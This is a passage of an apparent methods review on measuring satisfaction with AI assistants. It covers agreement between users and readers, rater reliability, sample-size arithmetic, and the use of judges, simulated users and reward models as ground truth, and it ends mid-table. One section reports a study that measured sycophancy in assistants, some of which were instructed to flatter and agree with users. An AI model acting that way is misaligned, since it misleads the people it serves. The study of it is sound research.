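Although the questions were meant to measure 18 qualities, many of the answers rose and fell together. Satisfaction, trust, intention to use the system and intention to buy formed one tight group. Accuracy, understanding, ease of use, usefulness, transparency and response quality formed another, and user control, adaptability and attentiveness formed a third. The three groups were also closely related to each other. Müller and colleagues call this a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences their answers to specific questions.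 One of the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues may have rated in the same way.

The workers' speed makes a halo effect plausible. They typically took 23 minutes to read ten conversations and answer 18 questions about each, which is less than eight seconds per answer, including reading time. But the answers may also be correlated because the qualities occur together. A recommender who misunderstands the request will probably suggest the wrong films and be less useful. To separate these explanations, researchers could have different people answer different questions about the same conversation. If ratings of usefulness and trust were still as closely correlated, one rater's general impression could not be the reason.

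Scores for humanness, rapport, novelty, explainability and the adequacy of the interaction were less closely related to scores on the other questions. Unreliable scores may explain some of this. If readers' errors on two questions were independent, the correlation between average scores for humanness and satisfaction could not exceed about √(0.41 × 0.69) = 0.53, even if the two qualities were perfectly correlated.

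The study has no ratings from the people who were looking for a film, so it can show how much outsiders agree about those people's satisfaction, but not whether the outsiders are right.

### Users of a voice assistant and readers of their transcripts

For a direct comparison, *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) used a voice assistant that guides people through recipes and home projects. It ran on Amazon's Alexa devices in the United States, often with a screen. Over 12 months the researchers collected about 30,000 conversations, and users rated about 5,000 of them (16.7%) from 1 to 5 at the end.

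The average rating was 3.44, with many scores at the extremes of 1 and 5. Ratings rose with progress:

| Users | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Never started a task | 3.05 |
| Started a task | 3.84 |
| Finished a task | 4.17 |

Finishing a recipe may make people happier with the assistant, but people who dislike the assistant may also give up before they start. The averages can't separate these explanations. Progress had a correlation of only 0.26 with the rating, so it leaves most of the variation unexplained. For example, two people can both reach the last step of a cake recipe and rate the assistant differently because only one cake rose.

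The researchers then selected 100 conversations, 20 for each rating from 1 to 5, and asked three annotators to rate the transcripts from the user's perspective. To calculate percent agreement and kappa, they counted ratings of 1 and 2 as negative and 3 to 5 as positive.

| Measure | Annotators with each other | Annotators with users |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Agreement on positive or negative | 80% | 61% |
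| Fleiss's kappa | 0.59 | 0.22 |

The annotators agreed with each other far more than with the users, so carelessness can't be the main reason for the gap. Ferreira and colleagues attribute it to stricter standards, because the annotators' average was 2.7 and the users' was 3.4. But 3.4 is the users' average across all the rated conversations, and the annotators rated only a sample. The sample contained equal numbers of each user rating, so the users' average in it was 3.0, only about 0.3 points higher than the annotators'.

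Strictness also can't explain the low rank correlation, because scoring every conversation lower would leave their order unchanged. The correlation is more likely low because the annotators lacked information the users had, and because the 100 users differed from each other in strictness and taste. Users' inconsistency from one moment to the next would also lower it.

### Two earlier comparisons

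Older studies found similar gaps. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2024), Chu, Ai and colleagues had people ask questions they wanted answered, while other people searched the web and replied as if they were an AI system. The users and three readers per conversation then rated satisfaction from 0 to 4.

In 33 conversations, the users' and readers' ratings differed by at least two points. The researchers looked for the reason in the users' suggestions and the readers' notes. Length was the reason in 13 cases, with the lower rater finding the replies too short in ten and too long in three. Two users disliked waiting for replies, which the readers didn't have to do. In eight cases the user gave no reason.

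The user gave the lower score in 29 of the 33 cases, but in the voice-assistant study readers gave lower scores on average. We therefore can't convert readers' ratings into users' ratings by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) compared the two kinds of rater on four chatbots designed to show empathy. Participants acted out an assigned emotional situation in a short conversation and then rated it. Three outsiders later rated each of the 1,920 conversations. The outsiders barely agreed with each other (alpha between 0.05 and 0.11), and their overall ratings correlated at 0.32 with the participants'.

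This gap is harder to attribute to hidden goals, because the participants were only playing a role. Some of it came from how the outsiders read the conversations. When GPT-4 rated the same dialogues using detailed instructions, its ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the participants' ratings, so the transcripts contained more evidence of the participants' opinions than the outsiders had used.

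Average scores for the chatbots agreed much better, with an ordinary correlation of 0.97 between participants and outsiders. But the rank correlation was only 0.61 and not statistically significant. The outsiders' ratings clearly separated only one chatbot from the rest, which probably accounts for much of the 0.97. Participants' scores also depended on whether the situation was happy or sad, an effect that did not appear in the outsiders' scores.

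### Why more readers don't recover the participant's view

Averaging outside ratings evens out the differences between readers, but it can't remove a mistake they share. If a hundred people read the conversation about the tap, most will see a good answer and a grateful user. Their average will be stable but still far from the user's 4.

The voice-assistant results show how little extra readers might help. Let r be the correlation between one reader and the users, and c the correlation between two readers. If all readers are equally good, the average of k readers has a correlation with the users of

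r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × c))

With r = 0.24 and c = 0.70, the formula gives a correlation of 0.27 for three readers and 0.28 for ten. However many readers we add, the correlation can't exceed 0.24 / √0.70, or about 0.29. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations, and r is uncertain because it comes from a sample of 100 conversations. But even if r were 0.42, about the top of its 95% interval, the limit would be 0.50.

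Discussion between readers doesn't bring their ratings closer to the users' either. In the study by Chu and colleagues, readers first rated alone, then reconsidered their scores twice, and finally met to settle their remaining differences. Their agreement with each other on whole conversations rose from a Fleiss's kappa of −0.13 to 0.96. The researchers also looked at pairs of conversations that the same user had rated differently. The readers preferred the same conversation as the user in 71.4% of these pairs before the revisions and 70.7% afterwards.

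A majority vote can discard the score of the reader who understood the user best. When two of the three readers originally gave the same score and the third gave a different one, the user's score matched the pair's in 48% of conversations, the third reader's in 37%, and neither in the rest.

A participant's score partly reflects their own strictness and momentary inconsistency, which have little to do with the assistant. Readers don't need to recover these, so they may not have misjudged the assistant as much as a low correlation with participants' scores would imply. The more important loss is the part of the participant's opinion that comes from their goal, their effort and the result.

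### Choosing between the two kinds of rating

A company that wants to know whether people find its assistant pleasant and useful should ask the people who used it. Their ratings are the most direct measure of that experience, even when they have overlooked an error. The main difficulty is that few people answer. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026), customers rated only 537 of 8,880 support sessions (6%), and those who rate may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Asking a random sample of users, and following up with those who don't reply, would represent users better than waiting for volunteers.

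Outside ratings are better for checking whether an assistant gave safe medical advice or followed a refund policy, provided the readers have the right expertise. Several people can read the same text, and researchers can bring in new readers years later or apply a new rubric to old transcripts, whereas a participant can't repeat a conversation as if it were new.

For many purposes it makes sense to collect ratings from both participants and readers. A student can be delighted with a tutor's wrong explanation, and only someone who knows the subject will notice the error. In other cases the reader lacks information, and researchers can supply some of it by asking participants, before they start, to write down their goal and what they have already tried.

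A second rating after the participant has used the advice would help too. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests assistants that operate a computer, has simulated users rate the result on delivery and again after verification. Two human readers gave the same score as the simulated user only about 37% of the time on delivery, but matched an automated outside judge 49% and 58% of the time. Simulated users are weak evidence of how people would respond, but the same design would work with real users. The person with the dripping tap could give one score when the conversation ends and another the next morning.

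## How many raters and conversations a fair comparison needs

One person's score is weak evidence of an assistant's quality, so companies and researchers compare averages. The number of raters and conversations they need depends on whether they want to rank two assistants, measure how good a single reply is, or find out how much people disagree.

### What averaging does

Averaging several raters' scores keeps the real differences between replies but reduces the variance that raters' strictness, preferences and momentary inconsistency add. With k independent raters, that variance is 1/k of what a single rater adds.

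If r is the single-rater reliability, a single rater adds a share 1 − r of the variance, and the reliability of the average is

r / (r + (1 − r) / k) = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Three psychiatrists scored mental health replies with a pooled single-rater reliability of 0.269. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of (3 × 0.269) / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.525 for the average of their scores.

| Psychiatrists | Reliability of their average |
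|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.65 |
| 11 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 0.90 |

About 11 psychiatrists are needed for a reliability of 0.80, and about 25 for 0.90. Jafari and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.245 to 0.293 for the reliability of a single rater, which means 10 to 13 psychiatrists are needed to reach 0.80. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because three psychiatrists are too few to show how much psychiatrists in general differ in strictness.

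Extra raters help most where single raters are least reliable. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, averaging four raters raised reliability from 0.28 to 0.61 for general information about mental health, but only from 0.82 to 0.95 for recognising the user's delusions.

The formula assumes that raters make their mistakes independently, so a high reliability doesn't rule out a mistake they all share.

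### A reliable average doesn't settle a dispute

As the number of raters grows, their average score approaches the mean of the population they came from. Suppose half of all psychiatrists give a reply a 4 and the other half give it a 2 because it lacks a statement that an AI wrote it. A panel of three could average anywhere from 2 to 4, while a panel of 100 will almost always average between 2.8 and 3.2. Adding raters doesn't settle whether the reply needed the statement.

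At a hospital where 80% of psychiatrists give the reply a 4, a large panel's average would be just as stable, but it would be about 3.6. A company therefore has to decide whose opinion it wants before deciding how many people to ask.

Ispir, Aslan and Akay (2026) make the same point about their own panel in *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses*. Three dentists scored four chatbots' replies to 33 questions from dental patients. The reliability of the dentists' average scores was only 0.349 for quality and 0.486 for accuracy. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single dentist's scores would have a reliability of about 0.15 and 0.24. The chatbots still differed significantly on both measures, and Gemini had the highest averages.

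These results are compatible because reliability here measures how well the dentists could tell individual replies apart, while each chatbot's average covers 33 replies. But Ispir and colleagues averaged the three dentists' scores before testing for differences, so the test suggests only that these dentists would favour the same chatbots on similar questions. It doesn't show whether three other dentists would favour them too.

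Professional translators also agreed better on averages than on single items. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had translators mark errors in machine translations from English into German and Chinese. The researchers measured agreement between two translators' rankings of the translation systems with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese on single documents, and rose to 0.69 and 0.85 when the rankings covered all the documents both translators had rated.

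### How many conversations a small gap requires

In SimulatorArena, the mean interaction ratings of seven assistants on document tasks spanned only 0.37 points. Suppose two assistants really differ by that much, and a company wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap with an ordinary significance test at the 5% level. If different people rate each assistant, the number of conversations needed per assistant is

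n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / gap²

SD is the standard deviation of the scores for one assistant. The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that gives an 80% chance of passing it. Dou and colleagues do not report the standard deviation, so let it be 1.5 points:

n = 2 × 7.84 × 1.5² / 0.37² = 258

Each assistant had 51 document conversations. A sample of that size has about a 24% chance of detecting a real gap of 0.37 points, and an 80% chance only if the gap is about 0.83 points. It is large enough to identify a clearly weaker assistant, such as Phi-3 medium, but not to rank all seven.

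*Mind the Style* (2026), an experiment on how chatbots' communication style affects users, used the same kind of calculation and arrived at about 64 people per group to detect a gap of half a standard deviation, and 170 to 180 per group for a gap of 0.3 standard deviations. The gap in the SimulatorArena example is smaller, at about a quarter of a standard deviation.

The number of conversations needed falls from 258 to 115 if the standard deviation is 1.0, and rises to 459 if it is 2.0. The matched pairs suggest that 1.0 is near the lower limit. Scores were one point apart in 36.6% of pairs and at least two points apart in 41.9%, so the mean squared gap was at least 2.04. The mean squared gap between two independent scores is twice the variance, so the standard deviation was at least about 1.0. However, the pairs include the two Phi-3 models, and scores for the other seven may have varied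 less.

Halving the gap a comparison must detect quadruples the number of conversations it needs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were 0.02 points apart, and detecting a difference that small would take about 88,000 conversations with each. A company should therefore choose the smallest gap that would change its decision and plan for enough conversations to detect it.

The observed gap of 0.37 is also a poor basis for planning because it is the difference between the highest and lowest of seven averages, which would usually differ by chance alone. If all seven assistants were equally good and the standard deviation were 1.5, the highest and lowest averages of 51 scores would differ by about 0.57 points. With a standard deviation of 1.0, they would still differ by about 0.38. The ratings therefore give no good reason to think that any of the seven was better than the others.

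The 258 conversations must also come from 258 different people. If each person has m conversations with the same assistant, and two of their scores have a correlation of ρ, then

effective number of conversations = actual number / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) credits this kind of correction to Kish's 1965 work. In Wang and colleagues' satisfaction ratings of replies about recipes, gifts and travel, a user's earlier score had a correlation of 0.33 with a later one, which gives a rough idea of ρ. With ρ at 0.33, if 52 people each had five conversations, the company would have 260 scores but only as much information as 112 independent ones.

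*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) avoids this mistake in calculating whether the study was large enough. Its 34 participants each compared several pairs of replies, but the researchers counted participants rather than choices.

### Letting each user rate both assistants

A company needs fewer raters if each one uses both assistants. Subtracting a rater's score for one assistant from their score for the other removes the effect of the rater's strictness, and also that of the task's difficulty if both conversations were about the same task. The result still reflects the rater's preference for one assistant, differences between the two conversations, and the rater's momentary inconsistency.

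If the two scores have a correlation of ρ, the number of users is

n = 2 × (1 − ρ) × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / gap²

For the same gap of 0.37 points and standard deviation of 1.5, this gives:

| Correlation between a user's two scores | Users | Conversations in total |
|---|---|---|
| Different users for each assistant | 516 | 516 |
| 0 | 258 | 516 |
| 0.33 | 173 | 346 |
| 0.5 | 129 | 258 |
| 0.7 | 78 | 156 |

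If each person scores both assistants, the company needs only half as many people, even when the two scores are uncorrelated. The number of conversations falls only if people who score one assistant high also tend to score the other high.

In this design, the first conversation can affect the second. Someone who has just learned how to solve a maths problem no longer needs a tutor for it, and a good first assistant may make the next one seem worse. Randomising the order stops this from favouring either assistant on average. Giving each user two similar problems avoids repeating the lesson, but differences between the problems add some noise.

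An outside rater can score any number of assistants on the same task. Riley and colleagues measured how much this helps by repeatedly drawing small studies from their translation ratings and checking whether the studies ranked the systems the same way. For German, having the same person rate every system's translation of a given document roughly doubled the stability of the rankings, compared with assigning translations freely. Giving each rater the same number of translations from every system, but of different documents, also helped, though generally less. This may be because it balances raters' general strictness but not their reactions to particular texts.

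Riley and colleagues also found that standardising each rater's scores helped most when the same person did not rate every system. A company that has the same person rate every system therefore has less need to standardise scores.

### Planning with generalizability theory

The Spearman-Brown formula treats everything except differences between items as one kind of error. Generalizability theory separates the sources of error, so a researcher can work out which ones a larger study would reduce. The researcher estimates the variance from each source, ideally with a crossed design, then divides each variance by the number of raters, items or occasions that a planned study would average over.

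The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* illustrates this with simulated requests and ratings. In the 120 requests, learners of English ask a professor for more time, and three human raters score each request from 0 to 5. Because the data are simulated, the numbers show how the method works but aren't evidence about real raters.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between requests | 0.871 | 62% |
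| Differences in strictness | 0.145 | 10% |
| Preference and momentary inconsistency | 0.391 | 28% |

For ranking the requests, which leaves strictness out, the reliability with k raters is

0.871 / (0.871 + 0.391 / k)

which is 0.69 for one rater and 0.87 for three. If the level of the scores matters, strictness counts as error too, so the 0.391 becomes 0.536, and reliability falls to 0.62 for one rater and 0.83 for three.

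The same variances can be used to plan a test of an assistant. Let the requests stand for its replies, and suppose the company can pay for 300 ratings. If every rater scores every reply, then

variance of the assistant's average = 0.871 / replies + 0.145 / raters + 0.391 / (replies × raters)

The square root of this is the standard error, a measure of how far the average is likely to be from its true value.

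| How the company uses 300 ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One rater scores 300 replies | 0.39 |
| 3 raters score the same 100 replies | 0.24 |
| 10 raters score the same 30 replies | 0.21 |
| 30 raters score the same 10 replies | 0.31 |
| 300 raters score one reply each | 0.07 |

One rater with 300 replies gives the worst result because extra replies don't average out that rater's strictness. The last plan, with 300 raters scoring one reply each, is by far the most precise because it averages over both raters and replies. Unlike a crossed design, however, it can't show whether a low score came from a poor reply or a strict rater. Recruiting and training 300 people may also cost much more than hiring ten.

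Relying on one rater for 300 replies is less of a problem when that person scores both assistants and the company only wants to know which is better. But if the rater prefers one assistant's style, that preference would still affect the result, no matter how many replies they read.

Real ratings can contain a very different mix of variances. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, ten faculty members judged exam questions to set a pass mark. Differences between the questions accounted for only 18% of the variance, differences in the judges' strictness for 16% and the remainder for 65%. Reliability for ranking the questions was 0.53 with four judges and 0.85 with 20, so 20 of these judges were about as reliable as three of the simulated raters.

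For this reason, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study to find the sources of variance before choosing the design. The pilot still needs enough raters to estimate how much they differ. In the tutorial's separate analysis of ratings by three language models, the estimated variance in the models' strictness was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A pilot with three human raters would also give an imprecise estimate.

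### More items or more raters per item

With a fixed budget, a researcher can collect one rating for each of many items or several ratings for each of a few. Studies seem to disagree about which is better.

Riley and colleagues found that simulated studies were consistently more stable when one translator rated each document than when two translators rated each of half as many documents. They counted a pair of studies as stable if every significant difference in the first went in the same direction in the second. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved a similar result for comparing the accuracy of two programs that sort items into two categories. They showed that the best way to find the more accurate program is to collect a single label for each of as many items as possible.

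A simple formula shows why. Let D be how much the real difference between two assistants varies from item to item, and E the variance that a single rater adds to the measured difference. With N items and K raters per item, and new raters for each item,

variance of the average difference = D / N + E / (N × K) = (K × D + E) / (N × K)

The budget fixes the total number of ratings, N × K, so the variance is lowest when K is 1. Rating a new item reduces the noise from raters as much as adding a second rater to the same item, and it also reduces the noise from the choice of items.

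Two other studies supported using more raters per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated ratings based on datasets that included one of toxic comments. They compared a system whose answers followed the same distribution as people's with a slightly altered one. When they used mean absolute error (the average distance between a system's score for an item and people's average score), having as many as 100 raters per item made the worse system easier to detect with a fixed budget. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the work to categorical ratings and found that the smallest sufficient budget almost always involved more than ten raters per item.

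Unlike Riley and colleagues, these researchers measured how closely systems matched human opinion on each item, and one rating is a poor measure of what people in general think. Suppose 30% of people find a comment toxic. One system correctly predicts 30%, and another predicts 0%. The table shows each system's average error, in percentage points, when the raters are a random sample.

| System's prediction | 1 rater | 3 raters | 10 raters |
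|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (correct) | 42 | 21 | 11 |
| 0% (wrong) | 30 | 30 | 30 |

With one rater, the observed share is either 0% or 100%. It is 0% in seven cases out of ten, so the system that always predicts 0% has the smaller average error. Collecting one rating on each of a million such comments would only make the wrong result more certain. Three raters per comment are enough for the correct system to have the smaller average error.

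Whether it helps more to add items or raters can depend on the metric, even on the same data. Homan and colleagues also counted the items on which one system was closer than the other to people's average rating. On this measure, adding items helped more than adding raters per item. They explain that small errors in an item's average often don't change which system is closer, but always change the mean absolute error.

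The two sides therefore disagree less than their recommendations suggest. Korn and Welty (2026) summarize the work on ratings in categories in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They write that more items are generally better for checking whether a system matches the majority vote, and more raters for capturing the range of opinion. A company choosing between two assistants by average rating should usually collect ratings on more conversations, but it needs many raters for each reply if it wants to know which replies divide people.

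Other differences between the studies may matter. Riley and colleagues used trained professionals and had at most three ratings of each translation, so they couldn't test whether ten ratings would help. Homan and colleagues relied on simulated ratings, and nobody had collected enough real ones to check the plans that called for 100 raters per item.

Korn and Welty also suggest that about 1,000 ratings can be enough. For every dataset they tested, this was enough on at least one metric, but not necessarily on all of them. Homan and colleagues needed at least 25 raters for each of 1,000 items, or 25,000 ratings, to reach significance with mean absolute error. The number of ratings needed also depends on how different the systems are, so no single number suits every comparison.

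### When the same rater scores many items

Homan and colleagues treated all ratings as independent, even though one person usually rates many items. A strict rater's scores are all low together, and a significance test that ignores this will underestimate the uncertainty. In the earlier example of three raters scoring the same 100 replies, the standard error was 0.24. It would be 0.10 if we treated the 300 ratings as coming from 300 different people but still counted only 100 replies.

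In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect using DICES, the safety ratings in which everyone scored the same 350 conversations. They used bootstrapping, which imitates repeating a study by drawing new samples from its data. They drew with replacement, so the same conversation or rater could appear more than once in a sample.

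The first procedure keeps track of raters across conversations:

1. Draw the conversations.
2. Draw one set of raters for the whole sample.
3. Take the score that each of these raters gave to each of these conversations.

The second procedure does not:

1. Draw the conversations.
2. For each conversation, make a new draw from the raters who scored it.
3. Take the scores those raters gave to that conversation.

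Suppose a study has five raters and one of them is very strict. If we draw five raters with replacement, there is a 26% chance that the strict one appears at least twice. When that happens in the first procedure, the strict rater counts at least twice in every conversation and lowers scores across the whole sample. In the second, the strict rater may appear twice for one conversation and not at all for the next, so the effect mostly evens out. So the first procedure shows how much the result could change with different raters, while the second greatly understates it.

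Pandita and colleagues tested the procedures on a simulated comparison in which they knew which system was better. They drew one sample of human ratings as the reference, a second to represent a good system, A, and a third to represent a worse system, B, in which they randomly altered some ratings. They then measured each system's accuracy, meaning how often it matched the reference's most common rating for each conversation. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the results with those from samples in which they had mixed A and B. The p-value is the share of mixed samples that showed a larger advantage for A than the unmixed samples did.

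| Share of B's ratings altered | Raters tracked | Raters not tracked |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | p = 0.045 at 5,000 ratings | p = 0.019 at 5,000 ratings |
| 20% | Not significant at any budget up to 50,000 | p = 0.017 at 25,000 ratings |

At 5,000 ratings, both procedures used 40 raters on each of 125 conversations, and both results were significant at the 5% level, but tracking the raters more than doubled the p-value. When B was only slightly worse, the difference was significant if the analysis ignored who gave each rating, but not if it tracked the raters.

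The results for the larger budgets are less certain because DICES contains only about 43,000 ratings per question. A sample of 50,000 has to reuse some of them, and a duplicated rater doesn't add the information a new one would.

Most studies don't have every rater score every item, so they can't use the first procedure unchanged. For a dataset of toxic comments in which each group of raters had scored a batch of 20, Pandita and colleagues drew whole batches first, then comments and raters within each batch. With this method, and with 30% of B's ratings altered, the smallest number of ratings that gave a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

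Participant ratings need a similar adjustment because, although each conversation has only one rater, the same user may rate several conversations. Researchers can draw users with replacement and include all of each drawn user's conversations. In SimulatorArena, they would draw from the 75 people who worked on documents rather than from their 459 conversations.

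## What the disagreement means for ratings used as ground truth

Automated judges, simulated users and reward models depend on human ratings. Researchers trust a judge or simulated user to test assistants on conversations that no person has rated if its results match people's ratings closely enough. They train reward models directly on human ratings.

Evaluators usually combine several people's ratings into a single standard, either the average or the majority's choice. If three out of five people call a reply helpful, the standard is "helpful", and a judge that calls it unhelpful is marked wrong. The standard doesn't show that two people disagreed, but their disagreement still limits how well any judge can do.

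### How noise limits measured agreement

A judge can't fully match scores that partly depend on who gave them and when. For correlations, the limit comes from the attenuation formula:

measured correlation = real correlation × √(reliability of the judge × reliability of the human scores)

The real correlation is the one we would find if neither the judge's scores nor the human scores contained noise. Suppose a judge always gives the same reply the same score, so its reliability is 1, and its real correlation with people is 0.9. If one person's scores have a reliability of 0.36, the measured correlation is 0.9 × √0.36 = 0.54. With a real correlation of 1, it would be 0.6. If five people rate each reply, their average has a reliability of 0.74 by the Spearman-Brown formula, and the first judge's measured correlation rises to 0.77.

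Two judges' correlations are therefore comparable only if the human scores they are measured against are equally reliable. Here, a judge with a correlation of 0.54 against single raters is better than one with 0.60 against the average of five raters, because the second judge's real correlation is only 0.70.

Dividing a measured correlation by its limit estimates the judge's true correlation with average opinion, provided that the judge's errors are independent of the raters'. But average opinion may itself be wrong. If the judge and most raters overrate long replies, that shared mistake raises the true correlation.

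### A model that agrees with people more than they agree with each other

Conlon and Schwardmann (*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026) studied whether assistants that tend to side with their users push them towards more extreme decisions. They had Claude Sonnet 4 read about 10,000 conversations, note which arguments the assistant had raised, and rate from 1 to 9 how much the assistant flattered the user and how much it agreed with them. To check Claude's answers, four research assistants answered the same questions about a sample of 160 conversations, and two of them rated each conversation.

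| What they judged | Measure | Model and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the assistant raised an argument | Percent agreement | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Flattery | Correlation | 0.453 | 0.223 |
| Agreement with the user | Correlation | 0.301 | 0.424 |

The model agreed with people more than they agreed with each other on arguments and flattery. The reverse was true on agreement with the user, but that difference was not statistically significant. The research assistants marked arguments as raised 31% of the time, so two people would agree about 57% of the time by chance. An agreement rate of 72.9% therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.37.

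Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the model was better at recognising arguments. If it was right 93% of the time and each person 84% of the time, with independent errors, two people would agree in

0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73

of cases, and the model and a person in

0.93 × 0.84 + 0.07 × 0.16 = 0.79

These results match the observed figures, but the arithmetic works equally well if we replace "right" with "gives the usual answer". Suppose most people overlook arguments that an assistant only hints at, and the model overlooks them even more consistently. The model would agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even though the few people who noticed the hints would be right. The 79.0% shows that the model's answers were typical of people's, but it doesn't show that they were more valid.

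The attenuation formula also affects how to interpret the flattery result. If two raters are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the correlation between them, here 0.223, equals the reliability of one rater. A perfect judge could then correlate with one person at no more than √0.223 = 0.47, and the model came close to that limit. However, an ordinary 95% interval for the 0.223 is about 0.07 to 0.37, so the limit could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.60.

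A correlation also does not show whether one rater scores higher than another. On a scale where 5 is neutral, people gave the ordinary version of the assistant an average of 5.4 for flattery and 5.8 for agreement, while the model gave it 6.3 and 7.5. The model's ratings therefore made the assistant look considerably more sycophantic than people's ratings did.

The experiment is better evidence of validity than these agreement figures, because the researchers had instructed some versions of the assistant to be more sycophantic and could check whether the ratings reflected that difference. Those instructions raised people's flattery ratings by 0.69 points and the model's by 0.63.

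Agreement between raters also doesn't make their scores valid if the conversations themselves are misleading. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives the example of raters who agree perfectly about conversations with an unrealistic simulated user. Their scores would be highly reliable but wouldn't show how the assistant serves real people.

### Why judges do better where people agree

For the dataset UPHELD, professional writers wrote realistic dialogues, such as a chef guiding a novice through a recipe, and language models proposed alternatives to each turn. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had five people rate how similar each proposed turn was to the writer's version in content and style, and whether the proposed turn was reasonable.

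The annotators' mean kappa was 0.33, and all five agreed on about 25% of items. The researchers then measured how well automated judges matched the most common human answer.

| Annotators who gave the most common answer | Yes-or-no judge | Judge with a 1 to 5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 0.755 | 0.34 |
| Three or four of five | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| All five | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Subasic and colleagues conclude that human disagreement is a valid measure of how difficult an item is. Difficult items may well confuse both people and judges. But even a judge that was equally good on every item would match the most common human answer less often when people disagree, because that answer is then more often wrong.

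Suppose each yes-or-no question has one right answer, each of five annotators gets it right 75% of the time, and the judge gets it right 93% of the time, however hard the question is.

| Vote | Majority is right | Judge matches the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 99.6% | 93% |
| 4 to 1 | 96% | 90% |
| 3 to 2 | 75% | 72% |

The judge seems to do much worse on the split votes, but only because the standard is noisier there. These annotators would be unanimous on 24% of items, close to the share in UPHELD. Noise in the standard can't explain everything, though, because the judge with the 1 to 5 scale reached only 0.63 even where all five people agreed. It must also have used the scale differently from them.

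A company that validates a judge only on unanimous items will therefore overestimate how well it matches people on the rest. A measure that matches people's ratings on one set of conversations may also match them less well on others. Subasic and colleagues combined several automatic measures into a single score. Its correlation with people's content ratings was 0.63 on UPHELD, but only 0.23 and 0.32 on two other collections of conversations that people had rated in the same way.

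### Simulated users and the level of averaging

Whether a simulated user seems a good substitute for people can depend on how many ratings researchers average before comparing the two. Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user in SimulatorArena's maths and document tasks and then rate each conversation. They tried eleven versions of the simulated user, most of which included a target message length or a profile of the real user drawn from that person's conversation. The table gives the range of rank correlations between the simulated and real users' ratings.

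| What they compared | Maths | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.24 to 0.38 | 0.25 to 0.34 |
| Averages for 27 groups, by assistant and difficulty or document type | 0.55 to 0.77 | 0.26 to 0.71 |
| Averages for the nine assistants | 0.85 to 0.97 | 0.17 to 0.47 |

In maths, the same simulators look poor in the first row and excellent in the last. Averaging removes most of the variation that comes from individual users and their conversations. Suppose the assistants' real averages have a variance of 1.1, roughly as in the maths data, and different users' scores for one assistant have a variance of 4. A simulator that knows every assistant's real average but nothing about individual users would have a correlation with single scores of

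√(1.1 / (1.1 + 4)) = 0.46

With about 47 conversations per assistant, its correlation with the assistants' observed averages would be

√(1.1 / (1.1 + 4 / 47)) = 0.96

A correlation of 0.9 across assistants doesn't show that a simulator can predict how a particular person's conversation will go. The estimate is also imprecise, because with only nine assistants its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.59 to 0.98.

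The level of averaging changes which simulator looks best. Dou and colleagues emphasise the 27 groups, where adding a profile of the user's interaction style raised the maths correlation from 0.61 to 0.77. Across the nine assistants, however, the simulator without a profile had the highest correlation, 0.97. The profiles may therefore be unnecessary for ranking tutors, but they are probably needed to find out which students a tutor fails.

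For documents, the rank correlations were low for a different reason. Seven of the nine assistants were nearly tied, so a tiny change in one average could move an assistant several places, and a rank correlation gives a swap between two nearly equal assistants the same weight as any other swap of neighbours. Ordinary correlations, which depend on the size of the gaps, were between 0.86 and 0.96, mainly because the simulators also gave the two Phi-3 models low scores.

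If a simulator placed the two Phi-3 models correctly and ordered the other seven at random, its rank correlation would average 0.53 but could be anywhere from 0.07 to 1. For example, the ratings of the finished documents were about as close together, yet the rank correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. Since the users' ratings don't establish a real order among the seven, we can't learn much about the simulators from either result. A more informative test would count only pairs of assistants that people's ratings clearly separate.

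### Reward models and judges on disputed replies

A reward model should give two replies similar rewards when raters disagree about which is better. This holds whether the raters had different tastes, as Zhang and colleagues believe, or some of them made mistakes, because in both cases it is uncertain which reply is better.

Zhang and colleagues found that reward models often favored one of two replies nearly as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed. One model, trained on HelpSteer2 to predict average scores, scored the two replies 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on a winner, and 1.34 points apart when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions. Training on every individual rating, instead of one combined rating per reply, did not solve the problem.

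An automated judge behaved similarly. The table shows how often it named a winner instead of declaring a tie.

| Pairs of replies | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
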